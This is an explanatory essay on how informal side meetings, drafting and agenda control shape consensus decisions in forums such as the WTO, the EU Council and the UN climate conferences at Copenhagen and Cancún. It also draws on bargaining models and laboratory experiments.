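# Informal side meetings and agenda setting in international AI governance forums

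## How a small meeting can shape a decision taken by everyone

International AI governance forums are the summits, UN bodies, standards committees and treaty talks where governments negotiate texts on artificial intelligence, often alongside companies and campaign groups. Much of that work takes place in side meetings, gatherings outside the official session where participants discuss or draft what the session will decide. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025), frameworks on AI have multiplied while only a few states take part continuously in the main ones, and states keep the decisive role in agenda setting. Agenda setting means deciding which questions come up, in what order, which ones are grouped together, and whose draft is used. Trade and climate diplomats have used side meetings for decades, and the fullest accounts of how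 these meetings work come from those two fields.

In November 2001, trade ministers from the 144 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) met in Doha, Qatar, to decide whether to open a new round of trade negotiations. The hard bargaining took place in a smaller room, to which 23 governments were invited, as Patel recounts in *New Faces in the Green Room* (2007). Professor Tandon, an official delegate of Uganda, stood outside while others strode past him, according to The Ecologist's *Playing Dirty at the WTO*. The conference overran, and the negotiators worked through the last night before presenting the final package, according to a protest statement from Friends of the Earth International, *150 civil society groups denounce Sydney WTO Mini-Ministerial as illegitimate and anti-democratic*. The ministers then adopted the declaration by consensus, meaning that nobody formally objected,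 and the Doha Round began.

### From the plenary to the corridor

The UN climate talks have many levels of meeting. *Becoming a UNFCCC delegate*, published by the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research institute, describes them for new negotiators from the poorest countries. The UNFCCC is the UN climate convention, which has 198 parties. The observers in the table are accredited participants without a vote, such as campaign groups, companies and universities.

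| Meeting | Who may enter | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary, the full official session | All parties, observers and the press | Published statements, an official report, the adopted decisions |
| Contact group | All parties; observers normally at the first and last meetings | A draft text for the plenary |
| Informal consultations | Parties, usually with two facilitators | No official record; a short summary for the contact group |
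| Informal informals | The parties in dispute, without country flags and often without a facilitator | A report back to the contact group |
| Friends of the chair | A few delegates whom the chair picks, with an eye to balance | Whatever the chair passes on |
| Presidency consultations | Group spokespeople and delegations with strong views, at the invitation of the host country's team | Whatever the president passes on, sometimes a new text |
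| Caucus | Members of one country group | A common position, which the group's coordinator then states |
| Side event | Anyone with a badge, and the general public in an outer zone | A public programme; no power over the text |

Only the plenary can adopt a decision, and the groups below it are supposed to report upward. A state's ability to follow those groups depends a good deal on the size of its delegation. A climate conference has around 100 agenda items and runs at most six formal meetings at a time, so the rest of the work happens in informal sessions, some of which never appear on the daily programme. The UN secretariat typically pays for three delegates from each least developed country, while other parties may bring 80 to 130. Interpretation into the six UN languages is provided only at or near the plenary level, and smaller meetings are held in English.

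IIED's imaginary diary of an African negotiator gives a fair idea of a conference's last night. An informal session clashes with the caucus, so the delegation splits. The conference president wants to see the group at 00:30. The informal session resumes at 2:00 with a new text from the president, and the delegates there agree on it at 4:30. Delegates who were absent have two and a half hours to read it before the closing plenary opens at 7:00.

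### Four ways of setting an agenda

A group can avoid losing on a question by keeping it off the agenda. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) called this "nondecision-making" and defined it as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They were arguing with political scientists who measured power by who won recorded decisions. One of these, Robert Dahl, concluded that a citizens' commission in New Haven, Connecticut, was weak because it never vetoed the mayor's proposals. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might just as plausibly have been so strong that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike.

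Silence on an issue is consistent with both explanations. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that nobody had turned the idea into a usable analytic tool, and that it did not separate covert control from a more general bias in the system. The objection has less force for conferences than for city politics. Delegates receive a provisional agenda in advance and adopt the final one in the opening plenary, so an observer can compare what a state asked for with what the conference took up. This comparison still misses any item that no state dared to request.

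Bundling means that participants must accept or reject a set of items as a whole. The WTO has done this through its "single undertaking", under which members accept every part of a negotiating round or none of it. A bundle can make a deal possible, since a state that makes concessions on farm goods may gain on services, but it can also let one disputed item block all the others. Goldstein and Sykes, two Stanford scholars, list the single undertaking and the consensus rule among the rigid rules that eroded American support for the WTO. A set of headings can also work as a bundle. In 2025 the facilitator of talks on WTO reform proposed dividing the subject into three tracks called Governance, Fairness and Future. *WTO Reform* (Naidu 2025), written for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, warns that informal structuring of this sort could change the negotiating priorities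 without anyone openly deciding to.

The order of agenda items matters partly because it affects which delegates are still present when each item is decided. Climate conferences often overrun by a day or two, and IIED notes that not every delegate can change a flight. Order also matters because a state that objects to the last open item, after everyone has traded concessions on the rest, puts the whole package at risk, whereas the same objection on the first morning risks very little.

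The first draft can also shape the decision. In the climate talks, the people chairing a group listen to general statements, consult privately where they see trouble, invite delegations to email wording, and then propose a text. The parties negotiate from that text, which is shown on a screen. A delegation that wants something else has to ask for square brackets around the wording it disputes, or propose a new paragraph and defend it. Once the chair declares a paragraph agreed, delegations understand that they should not reopen it. A delegation that stays silent or is in another room in effect accepts the drafter's wording.

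### The green room and the argument about consensus

WTO members have equal formal standing. Each sits on the main councils and can block a decision by objecting. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) argues that the practice is quite different, and distinguishes two kinds of bargaining that can both end in consensus. In law-based bargaining, states respect the procedural rules and use only the powers those rules give them, so the results are roughly symmetrical and Pareto-improving, meaning that some states gain and none ends up worse off. In power-based bargaining, strong states bring in pressure from outside the rules, "invisibly weighting" a process in which every member formally counts the same. Consensus results can then be lopsided, and some states may end up worse off.

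Steinberg found that states launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining but closed them through power-based bargaining, and the close is when a round produces binding law. The European Community and the United States dominated agenda setting throughout, even though decisions were taken by consensus, an arrangement Steinberg called "organized hypocrisy". They had a reason to keep the consensus rule, because it made other states reveal what they could and could not accept, and they used that information to write the next proposal.

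Most people associate this criticism with the WTO's "green room" meetings, named after the director-general's conference room. The WTO's guide to its organization describes them as gatherings of 20 to 40 delegations, usually at the level of their heads, which the director-general or the minister chairing a conference can call. The WTO justifies them by saying that members almost never change position in front of the full membership, so somebody has to find the compromise elsewhere. It also says that chairs must report back regularly and that the whole membership still takes the final decision. Steinberg does not really dispute this. The full membership takes the final decision, but when it can only accept a finished package or wreck the conference, it does so on terms that others chose.

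Patel's history of the room shows that who gets in can change. Fewer than eight countries typically took part during the Tokyo Round of 1973 to 1979. At Singapore in 1996, the inner circle had 34 of 128 members. At Seattle in 1999, the American chair called a select group together to rescue the declaration, excluded governments complained in public, and the conference collapsed. At Doha two years later, 14 of the 23 invited governments were developing countries. Some represented whole groups, with Kenya speaking for the African, Caribbean and Pacific states and Tanzania for the least developed countries. By the Hong Kong conference of 2005, admitting group coordinators was well established.

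The African, Caribbean and Pacific group and the least developed countries' group gained seats in the small meetings even though their share of the world economy was the same as 15 years before, so economic weight alone does not explain who was admitted. Patel gives part of the credit to organisation, because a coordinator who reports back to the group after a meeting helps the chair as well as the members. The gain was partial, since from 2004 much of the real bargaining moved to even smaller meetings of four or six governments, including the United States, the European Union, India and Brazil.

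Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, explains weaker states' acceptance of such practices as an exchange. In ordinary times, weak states get more formal control than their size would bring them. In return, powerful states, which might otherwise leave, are allowed to bypass the rules when their interests are strongly engaged. Other scholars in the journal issue that Stone introduces put more weight on convenience, and one of them, Kleine, disputes that state power explains informal lawmaking in the European Union. WTO members seem to hold both views. At a retreat in July 2024, summarized by Ølberg (2024) in *Takeaways and Follow-up Suggestions from the 8 July Retreat*, they widely acknowledged that green rooms were useful. They also suggested written guidance for them, fairer representation and, where possible, live streaming.

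### Four states and one text

A small model helps separate the effect of the decision rule from that of the drafter. Four states negotiate how strict a common rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. States 20, 40, 60 and 80 are each named for the strictness they want. If they reach no agreement, strictness stays at 10. Each state accepts any text at least as close to its preferred strictness as 10 is.

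State 20 is 10 points away from the fallback, so it accepts any text from 10 to 30. In general, a state that wants *w* accepts texts from 10 to 2*w* − 10. State 40 therefore accepts texts from 10 to 70, and States 60 and 80 accept anything from 10 to the top of the scale.

Under consensus, all four states must accept the text, so nothing above 30 passes. Who drafts matters little, because State 20 would write 20 and any of the others would write 30. If three votes out of four suffice, State 80 can ignore State 20 and write the strictest text that State 40 will accept, which is 70. If State 40 drafted instead, it would write 40, and that would also pass. Under the voting rule, the result can therefore range from 20 to 70 depending on who drafts.

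The order in which the meeting considers drafts also affects the outcome. If it takes State 40's draft first and adopts it, a strictness of 40 becomes the fallback, and no later text can win three votes. If State 80's draft comes first, a text at 70 passes, but States 20, 40 and 60 would then accept an amendment down to 50, so the text at 70 survives only if the chair closes the item.

States 60 and 80 could also walk away and sign a coalition text, a declaration that binds only the states that sign it. That text can reach 80, because State 60 prefers 80 to 10. The other two states would stay at 10.

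Whether a strictness of 80 in two states is better than 30 in all four depends on where the regulated activity takes place. If a share *s* of it is in the two signing states, the average strictness is 10 + 70*s*, which exceeds the consensus text's 30 once *s* is above two sevenths, about 29 per cent. If activity moves to the other states after the signing, *s* falls and so does the coalition text's advantage. Coalitions also have trouble getting the wider organization to adopt their text. Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* records that 66 WTO members asked in February 2025 to add their agreement on electronic commerce to the organization's rules, and that a handful of others blocked it.

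The model also shows how a private meeting can help. A drafter who does not know State 20's limit may propose 35, which State 20 would reject, leaving strictness at 10. Quiet consultations beforehand would have revealed that the limit is 30. A text at 30 brings each of the other three states 20 points closer to its wish than no agreement would, and leaves State 20 no worse off. Steinberg's lopsided consensus appears if a powerful state can change the fallback, say by threatening to leave so that the existing rules lapse and strictness drops to 0. State 20 will then not object to any text up to 40, even though a text above 30 would leave it worse off than when the talks began.

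These numbers leave out payments between states, persuasion and reputation. Patel points out that dependence on aid and trade preferences makes poor countries easy to draw away from a coalition. Persuasion can change what a state wants, which the model treats as fixed, and experimenters have tested how private talk affects bargaining. A lone objector has to face the other delegations next year, and Stone notes that powerful states attract bad publicity when they influence the process too openly.

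### Two measures

A strict text is of little use if nobody can tell whether its signatories obey it. This can be measured by looking for checkable commitments, which name who will do what by when so that outsiders can see whether they were kept. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, for example, developed countries committed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of five per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Countries can still abandon checkable commitments, as Canada did when it withdrew from the protocol in 2011. The Doha declaration, by contrast, promised that negotiations would be "conducted in a transparent manner" but set no date and no test for transparency.

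The other measure is inclusion, which has three steps: being present, being able to change the text, and endorsing the result. A state can pass one step and fail another, as Uganda did at Doha. Its delegate attended the conference but not the small meeting. Tanzania was in that meeting on behalf of the least developed countries, including Uganda, and could ask for changes for them. WTO members keep no records of such meetings, so Ugandans could learn what Tanzania had asked for only from people who were there. Uganda endorsed the declaration in the sense that it did not object.

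## What experiments and EU Council records show about private bargaining

In the four-state model, quiet consultations helped because they revealed the most that a reluctant state would accept. Economists have tested whether people use private talk this way by running the same laboratory negotiation with and without it. Real ministerial meetings can't be repeated like this, but the Council of the European Union (EU), where national ministers negotiate EU laws, has decades of records spanning a period when its formal meetings became much more public.

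### Dividing money by majority vote

The usual experiment is a game that Baron and Ferejohn published in 1989. A computer picks one member of a group at random to propose how to divide a sum of money, and the group votes. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and the computer picks again, until a proposal passes.

Agranov and Tergiman (2014), in *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, had 235 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play this game in groups of five. Each group had 250 tokens, worth five dollars, and needed three votes to pass a proposal. Each rejection reduced the remaining tokens by 20 per cent. Most students played 15 rounds and some played 30, in a new group each time. In some sessions, once they knew who the proposer was, they could also type messages to the whole group or privately to any member. The chat closed when the proposer submitted a proposal,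 and promises made in it were not binding.

In theory, the proposer should give 40 tokens to each of two members, keep 170 and leave the other two with nothing. If a proposal is rejected, 200 tokens remain and any of the five members may become the next proposer, so each can expect 40 on average. A member should therefore accept 40 now, and the proposer needs only two votes besides their own. Chat should make no difference, because a member who promises to accept less than 40 has no reason to keep the promise.

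In the last five rounds, proposers kept 110 tokens on average without chat and 144 with it, so chat reduced the other four members' combined share from 140 tokens to 106. Chat did not speed up agreement, since at least 85 per cent of first proposals passed with or without it. Without chat, students who played 30 rounds kept no more as proposers than those who played 15, so extra practice did not substitute for chat.

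The messages suggest why. By the last rounds, someone named a price for their vote in 93 per cent of conversations, and the person who raised the subject was usually a member hoping for a share. One wrote "shoot me 40 for an auto yes". Fewer than a tenth of the messages about prices went to the whole group. Proposers learned how little each member would accept, and members undercut one another for a place in the majority. In the last rounds with chat, nine out of ten successful first proposals gave little or nothing to two of the five members, even though both had been present and free to write to the proposer and so had passed the first step of inclusion.

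### When everyone must agree

In *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2018), 155 students from the same university played the same game, except that all five members had to vote yes. A proposer now has to pay 40 tokens to each of the other four members, so theory predicts that the proposer will keep 90. The table gives the results of both experiments in the last five rounds. The proposer's share is the average for proposals that passed at the first vote.

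| Votes needed | Chat | Tokens the proposer kept, out of 250 | First proposals that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | No | 110 | 13% |
| 3 of 5 | Yes | 144 | 15% |
| 5 of 5 | No | 64 | 44% |
| 5 of 5 | Yes | 50 | 7% |

Under unanimity without chat, groups lost about 15 per cent of their money to delay. Delay became more common as groups gained experience; in the opening round, only 6 per cent of first proposals failed. With chat, groups kept 99 per cent of the money, and 94 per cent of the proposals that passed at the first vote gave every member exactly 50 tokens.

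The students also talked differently. They had the same private channel as before, but more than 90 per cent of those who discussed the game wrote only to the whole group. Four in five conversations included appeals to fairness, and in about one in five somebody asked for a better share. The students had no reason to undercut one another, because the proposer needed every vote. In the last rounds, 12 of the 75 groups did not chat, yet most of their proposals were also equal splits, and nearly all passed. Earlier conversations had probably taught the students what to expect from one another.

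These results matter for the WTO, the UN climate talks and other forums that work by consensus. A drafter there cannot simply win over the majority that asks for least, so there is reason to expect that talks before a text appears will reduce failures and make the outcome more equal. The results support secrecy less strongly, because the students could have talked in private and mostly chose not to.

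Consensus is also looser than unanimity in a laboratory, because a delegate's silence counts as agreement, while every student had to vote. If willing states can leave and sign a coalition text, its drafter no longer needs everyone, and states may again have an incentive to undercut one another. In *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman also tested a remedy for such cases by requiring all messages to be public when members competed for the proposer's favour. Competition weakened and outcomes became more equal.

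These numbers may not apply to diplomacy. The players were students who changed groups after every round, while diplomats meet the same colleagues for years and remember broken promises. The students were dividing money, which has an obvious fair split of 50 tokens each. Limits on emissions and rules on AI testing have no such obvious solution, and some delegations will treat them as matters of principle. Each student could write to all the others, so the experiments did not reproduce a green room that leaves most members outside. The software paid out whatever a group agreed, so students could not rescue a deal by making it vague, as negotiators often can. The experiments therefore do not show whether private talk leads to more or fewer checkable commitments.

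### Stasavage's argument about open and closed doors

Unlike the students, who bargained only for themselves, a minister bargains for voters, who may or may not be able to watch. *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (Stasavage 2004) models how this affects bargaining. Two representatives negotiate, each on behalf of a public that does not know whether its representative shares its views. The representatives also know more than the public about the smallest offer each side would accept, so when one of them makes a concession, people at home cannot tell whether it was necessary or a betrayal.

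In this model, representatives who care a good deal about their reputation keep closer to what their public wants when talks are public. They are also tempted to posture, which means taking an uncompromising position to prove their loyalty, even though this raises the risk that the talks fail. Behind closed doors they can make concessions, but they can also more easily ignore the people they represent. Both the benefit and the drawback of openness come from the representative's fear of looking disloyal. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* models a similar effect for competence, in which unskilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to look skilled when the people they work for can watch.

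The Council itself made this kind of argument in court. After the British newspaper The Guardian challenged its secrecy in 1994, the Council told the EU's Court of First Instance that its members often had to move away from their national instructions to reach agreement, and that they would be less willing to do so if the minutes could become public at any time. The court ruled that the Council had to use proper discretion in classifying documents.

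Publicity may also improve the arguments that negotiators use. The London School of Economics' *The trade-off between transparency and efficiency in EU decision making* uses political theorist Jon Elster's phrase "civilising force of hypocrisy" to describe how public scrutiny pushes states to drop selfish arguments, sincerely or not. The unanimity experiment fits this fairly well, since students asked for equality in front of the group, while the few who wrote privately tended to lobby for themselves.

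### Lunch at the Council

The Council is a good place to look for these effects because it changed from a closed body to a fairly open one. It had no formal transparency rules before 1992, according to *Transparency in the EU Council of Ministers* (Hillebrandt, Curtin and Meijer, 2014). A 2001 regulation made public access to documents the default. Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, the public has been able to watch live video of ministers debating laws. Meetings also became more crowded as new countries joined, and one official compared the room to a Brussels railway station at rush hour.

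Kleine and Huntington (2024), in *Negotiating with your mouth full*, argued that ministers respond to openness by moving sensitive discussions elsewhere. They assembled data on Council meetings from 1990 to 2019 and on the informal breaks, mostly lunches, during which nobody takes minutes. The use of these breaks rose substantially, and ministers often used them to discuss controversial topics. Their use correlated with steps towards greater transparency and with worries about political opposition at home, notably Euroscepticism.

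For an early draft with data up to 2018, Kleine listed every Council meeting and searched the agendas, minutes and press releases for the words "lunch", "breakfast" and "dinner". A meal counted only if it included a majority of the members. The search found 790 meals across 2,270 meetings, or roughly one for every three meetings. The number of meetings stayed close to 39 per half-year, but the share with a meal jumped around 1995, 2000 and 2005, and fell around 2013.

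Each country has at least five people in the room during an EU Council session, but only one, normally the minister, at the working lunch that interrupts it. The responsible EU commissioner and a senior official from the Council's secretariat also attend the lunch. Nobody circulates papers, and there is very little language interpretation. The country that holds the Council presidency usually picks the topic beforehand with the secretariat, so lunches also involve agenda setting.

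The lunch topics were not random or trivial, which Kleine took as evidence that ministers were not simply taking longer breaks in longer meetings. Foreign ministers mostly discussed conflicts such as the one between Israel and the Palestinians. Finance ministers often reported only a talk on the "economic situation", but trade, taxation and the International Monetary Fund also came up frequently. Some lunches dealt with draft laws on the day's agenda, although the Lisbon Treaty requires the Council to deliberate on these in public. In 2013 the presidency interrupted a public session of farm ministers on agricultural subsidy reform and announced a compromise after lunch. It did not say which governments had won concessions or given up demands, so outsiders could not tell who had changed the text.

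The size of openness's effect is harder to determine. Two of the three jumps, those around 1995 and 2005, came when new members joined, so crowding may explain as much as publicity does. None of the three followed the start of live video in 2009, the most drastic opening. Crises may also have contributed, since finance ministers had more recorded meals than any other group of ministers during the financial crisis years of 2007 to 2011. Kleine's count also depends on what officials chose to report. They told Kleine that their reporting practice had not changed, but one also remarked that when all meetings were secret, it hardly mattered whether a discussion took place over a meal or in the session. The news agency Agence Europe recorded a few lunches in the 1990s that the official documents omit, so some of the early increase may reflect more complete reporting.

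The motive is not settled either. Euroscepticism is one of the correlates in the published article, which suggests that ministers were avoiding critics at home, as Stasavage's model predicts, but the early draft found only a weak link between meals and domestic conflict. Officials whom Kleine interviewed said that with so many people in the room, ministers had begun to read out prepared statements, and lunch was where they could still have a conversation. Both motives would lead to the same lunches, so counting lunches cannot easily separate them.

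The count also leaves out gatherings too small to include a majority of ministers, and anything that happens before a meeting starts. National leaders, who meet in a separate body called the European Council, hold caucuses before their summits. In 2025, 14 of the 27, led by Italy, Denmark and the Netherlands, were meeting privately beforehand to press for stricter migration policy, according to The Irish Times' *Barry's tea, brack and quiet deals*.

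### Did openness make agreement harder?

Hagemann and Franchino (2016), in *Transparency vs efficiency?*, examined the EU Council's legislative work from 1999 to 2014 and interviewed 23 politicians and senior officials. They found that publishing records of governments' positions did not lead to deadlock or longer negotiations, which it should have done if posturing were a serious problem.

Their explanation is about bluffing. Suppose one government demands an amendment and hints that it will otherwise block the law. The other governments value the original law at 10, the amended law at 6 and no law at 0. If they refuse, they get 10 if the threat was a bluff and 0 if it was real, so refusing is worth 10 times the probability of a bluff. They do better to give in as long as that probability is below 60 per cent. When bluffing carries little penalty, governments that would never block the law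 also threaten to do so. Once bluffs become common, the others start refusing some demands. Occasionally they refuse a government that meant its threat, and the law fails. A published record discourages bluffing, because a government that announces firm opposition and then votes yes loses credibility with its colleagues. Fewer governments then bluff, and the remaining threats are easier to believe.

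This does not really refute Stasavage's account, in which negotiators worry about voters rather than colleagues. Publishing a list of positions also differs from filming the negotiations. Both accounts could be right if ministers put their positions on record and then traded concessions over lunch. The private meal would then partly explain why openness did so little damage. No one has tested this directly, but in a 2024 summary of their research, *How lunch breaks reduce transparency and help EU leaders reach agreement*, Kleine and Huntington argue that lunches make agreements easier to reach but reduce transparency.

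It is hard to prove that a particular lunch caused a particular deal, because the presidency chooses the subject and may pick one on which ministers are already close, or one on which they have tried everything else. A fair test would need similar laws that ministers negotiated without informal meetings, and the EU now has hardly any. Egendal (2025), in *The Corridors of Power in Brussels*, interviewed and observed participants in trilogues, the closed meetings where the Council, the European Parliament and the European Commission work out a common text. In the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, every legislative agreement came at the first reading or early in the second, which generally means that negotiators had settled the text informally before Parliament's formal vote.

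The Covid pandemic suspended ministers' lunches. In 2020 and 2021 ministers met by video and took their decisions in writing, and disputes risked becoming harder to resolve. But it is hard to separate the effect of losing the lunches, because ministers also lost their formal in-person sessions and passed more of the work to their ambassadors in Brussels, who went on meeting in person.

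## Copenhagen 2009 and Cancún 2010: two ways to run closed climate talks

Every EU government has a seat at a Council lunch, but most governments at a UN climate conference have no seat in the small meetings that settle the final disputes. Any of them can still object in the plenary afterwards. Several objected in Copenhagen in December 2009, and the conference failed to adopt a deal that all the large powers had backed. A year later in Cancún, Mexico, the next conference adopted much of the same deal over one state's objection. Both conferences had the same parties and worked by consensus, so comparing them gives some idea of how much it matters how a host runs private talks.

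### Copenhagen: the host's text and the leaders' text

Delegates came to Copenhagen to finish a two-year negotiation on what would follow the Kyoto Protocol's first targets, which ran until 2012. One working group dealt with new targets under the protocol, and another with action by all parties, including the United States, which had never joined the protocol. The second group's text had grown to nearly 200 pages, with thousands of square brackets around disputed wording, according to the *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows UN environmental talks.

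Denmark, which held the presidency as host, prepared its own compromise text and reportedly showed it to selected countries at a November meeting. During the first week of the conference, The Guardian published a leaked document that some veteran negotiators recognised as an earlier draft of this "Danish text". On Wednesday 16 December, as national leaders began to speak, the presidency announced that it would table two texts based on the working groups' drafts. Many delegations objected that only texts written by the parties should count. A plenary planned for 1:00 pm opened at 10:00 pm, and its chair explained that the president was "consulting on how to conduct consultations".

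The Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, had taken over as conference president that day from Connie Hedegaard. On Thursday morning Rasmussen gave way and accepted the working groups' texts as the basis for negotiation. Some delegates regretted this because ministers could hardly negotiate from texts with so many brackets. That evening the EU, Japan and others asked for a friends-of-the-chair group. The G77 and China, the main group of developing countries, replied that any such group would have to be open-ended and that each negotiating bloc should choose its own representatives. Hedegaard, who was chairing, closed the meeting without settling the matter. Drafting groups kept working, but when they reported back at 3:00 am on Friday, the last scheduled day, most had made little progress.

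The leaders then negotiated a text themselves. The UN secretariat had no official list of who took part. A US delegate put the number at about 30 countries and Venezuela's delegate at 25. Monheim (2015), in *The management of multilateral negotiations*, counts 30 leaders in the room and 90 left out. The group included poorer countries as well as rich ones. Grenada, represented by its prime minister, spoke for the Alliance of Small Island States, Lesotho for the least developed countries, Ethiopia for the African Union and Algeria for the African Group. Only the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa attended the last session, where they settled the core issues. President Obama announced the result, the Copenhagen Accord, to the media and left for Washington. Many delegates first learned of it on the internet.

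Rasmussen opened the closing plenary at 3:00 am on Saturday 19 December and asked delegates to read the Accord, consult for an hour and decide. Tuvalu called it disrespectful to announce a deal before the conference had seen it. Bolivia took offence at having 60 minutes to decide on "the lives of millions of people". Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan also objected. The EU, Japan and most developing countries wanted to adopt the Accord, and so did the spokespeople for the African Group, the least developed countries and the small islands.

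Britain proposed adopting the Accord and recording the names of those who disagreed. Other delegations objected that this broke the rules of procedure, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the talks on behalf of developing countries. The group also noted that China and India, the most active developing countries in the small meeting, did not urge anyone to adopt the text. Rasmussen concluded that the Accord could not be adopted by consensus and suspended the plenary at 8:03 am. The UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, joined consultations on the floor. At 10:35 am a vice-president, Philip Weech of the Bahamas, proposed that the conference merely "takes note" of the Accord, and delegates agreed. They then argued for hours about how a country could sign up, and the meeting closed at 2:14 pm.

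Admitting group coordinators, a normal practice at the World Trade Organization by 2005, did not prevent the revolt. Grenada said it stood by both the document and the process, while Tuvalu, a member of the same island group, rejected both. A coordinator can represent a group in a small meeting, but under consensus each member can still object. The coordinators at Copenhagen also had no real chance to consult their members before the media reported the deal. Even China, which had attended the last session, asked what it would mean legally to associate with a text negotiated by a "very small group".

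The Accord's commitments were only partly checkable. It asked developed countries to submit emission targets for 2020 by 31 January 2010, and outsiders could easily see who met that deadline. But the countries chose their own targets, and the tables for them were still blank on the night of the deal. Developed countries also promised to provide nearly US$30 billion for 2010 to 2012 and to mobilise US$100 billion a year by 2020. Outsiders could compare these totals with what arrived, but the Accord did not say how much each country owed, so every donor could blame the others for a shortfall. The Accord also set no year for global emissions to peak.

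The conference had not adopted the Accord, so it worked as a coalition text that countries joined one by one. Over 140 had joined by the end of 2010, and more than 80 had submitted targets or other plans, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010).

### Cancún: small meetings with an open door

Mexico held the next presidency and expected suspicion. In the first days at Cancún, delegates passed on rumours of a "Mexican text" and of closed meetings planned for the second week. Patricia Espinosa, the foreign minister and conference president, said every day that no such text existed and that every party could attend every meeting. Her team still used small groups, including what the Bulletin calls "green room" meetings with Espinosa. It had also held informal consultations for months beforehand on finance and how to monitor commitments.

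On Sunday 5 December, Espinosa told an informal meeting of all parties how the ministers arriving for the second week would help. Chee, in *COP President announces Ministerial inputs, assures transparent process*, lists the pairs, each with one minister from a developed country and one from a developing country:

| Subject | Ministers |
|---|---|
| Shared vision, including the long-term goal | Sweden and Grenada |
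| Adaptation to climate change | Spain and Algeria |
| Finance, technology and capacity building | Australia and Bangladesh |
| Emission cuts and how to verify them | New Zealand and Indonesia |
| Kyoto Protocol | United Kingdom and Brazil |

Espinosa said that the ministers would support the working groups' chairs rather than replace them, and would not draft compromise wording or convene sessions of their own. They would approach any delegation they thought they should consult, whether or not it had a minister in Cancún. She even reported on Saturday's welcome dinner, at which "no papers were distributed and no negotiations took place". The secret talks at Copenhagen had reportedly begun with a dinner for selected leaders.

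Delegations tested these promises. Egypt asked how a country could reach the ministers, and whether they would hold meetings or consult on their own. Espinosa answered by rereading parts of her statement. Pakistan asked how the ministers would report to the working groups, and she promised constant communication with the chairs. Three days later she reported to all parties again. Espinosa (2010) said in *Informal stocktaking plenary* that every country had to "know what is happening" and be able to see that the talks had taken its views into account. Because nobody had yet read the newest draft, she closed the meeting without taking comments and invited delegations to raise their concerns in the consultations. The open plenaries kept everyone informed, but delegations still had to go to the small meetings to change anything. Going to all of them was hard for small delegations, and *Levelling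 the Playing Field* (2011), by the campaign group UNfairplay, found that 15 per cent of delegations had five people or fewer.

The presidency did eventually produce its own texts. Raman's *Cancun texts adopted, overriding Bolivia's objections*, written for Third World Network, describes the last day, Friday 10 December. The presidency issued the Kyoto Protocol text around noon and the longer text on action by all parties at about 5:00 pm, both without brackets or options. Each carried a note that parties had urged the president to produce it. Espinosa presented the texts at 6:00 pm, gave delegates three hours to review them and reconvened the meeting at 9:15 pm. Raman says the presidency offered the texts on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and Espinosa told delegates that any change would need the support of others.

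Monheim writes that Mexico "refrained from drafting a compromise text". That is hard to reconcile with this account, or with Monheim's own remark that delegates gave Espinosa a standing ovation after she released the compromise text. Mexico did avoid introducing a draft before the parties had worked on their own, but on the last evening its presidency controlled the text at least as firmly as Denmark had hoped to.

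### Overruling Bolivia

Only Bolivia objected to adopting the package. Its ambassador to the UN, Pablo Solón, argued that voluntary pledges would replace Kyoto's binding targets and could lead to about 4°C of warming. The draft also took note of developed countries' targets in a document that did not yet exist, and a Bolivian delegate called this a "blank cheque". The texts left out a workshop on clean technology patents that Bolivia had proposed as a compromise. Bolivia was present and spoke at length, but it could not change the text and did not endorse it.

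Solón said that consensus required the absence of any explicit objection. Espinosa replied that consensus did not give one country a veto over 193 others, promised to record Bolivia's position, and brought down the gavel. The Hindu's *Mix of optimism, consensus and compromise at Cancun* puts the adoption of the Cancún Agreements at about 3:45 am on Saturday. Solón was right on the usual definition of consensus, but Espinosa had some leeway because the parties to the climate convention had never adopted their rules of procedure. They apply a draft of the rules, leaving out the one on voting because they cannot agree on it. The US delegate argued that their practice had been closer to "general agreement" than to consensus.

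Bolivia does not fit the four-state model described earlier, in which a state that wants strict rules accepts any improvement over no deal. Solón thought the package was worse than no deal because it weakened the case for renewing Kyoto's targets. The ruling also mattered for other small states, since a state that objects alone now has less reason to expect to stop a text. It left unclear how many objectors would be enough. At Copenhagen, a US delegate had counted "five or six" opponents, and Rasmussen treated them as enough to prevent adoption.

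The Cancún Agreements made the pledges from Copenhagen part of the UN process. They also set up a Green Climate Fund, a committee on adaptation and a registry for developing countries' plans, and outsiders could check whether these were created. The agreements were vaguer about the Kyoto Protocol. Governments that wanted new binding targets got only an assurance that the working group should "aim" to finish "as soon as possible" and in time to avoid a gap after 2012, with no fixed deadline.

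### Did better management make the difference?

Monheim interviewed 55 people for about an hour each, including senior negotiators from all the coalitions, UN officials and the organisers in both host countries. The table combines some of the results with other differences between the conferences.

| | Copenhagen | Cancún |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewees who called the process transparent | None | 76% |
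| Interviewees' view on inclusion | 97% called it exclusive | 87% called it inclusive |
| National leaders | About 115 attended | 22 gave speeches |
| Time to review the final text before the plenary discussed it | 1 hour | About 3 hours |
| Objections to adoption | "Five or six" countries, by a US count | Bolivia |
| Earlier compromise to build on | A long text full of brackets | The Copenhagen Accord |

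All the major powers supported the final text at both conferences, and countries' interests barely changed in a year, so neither power nor interests can explain why Cancún adopted its text and Copenhagen did not. How the hosts ran the talks did change, and Monheim (2016), in *The 'power of process'*, concludes that this explains "much of the difference".

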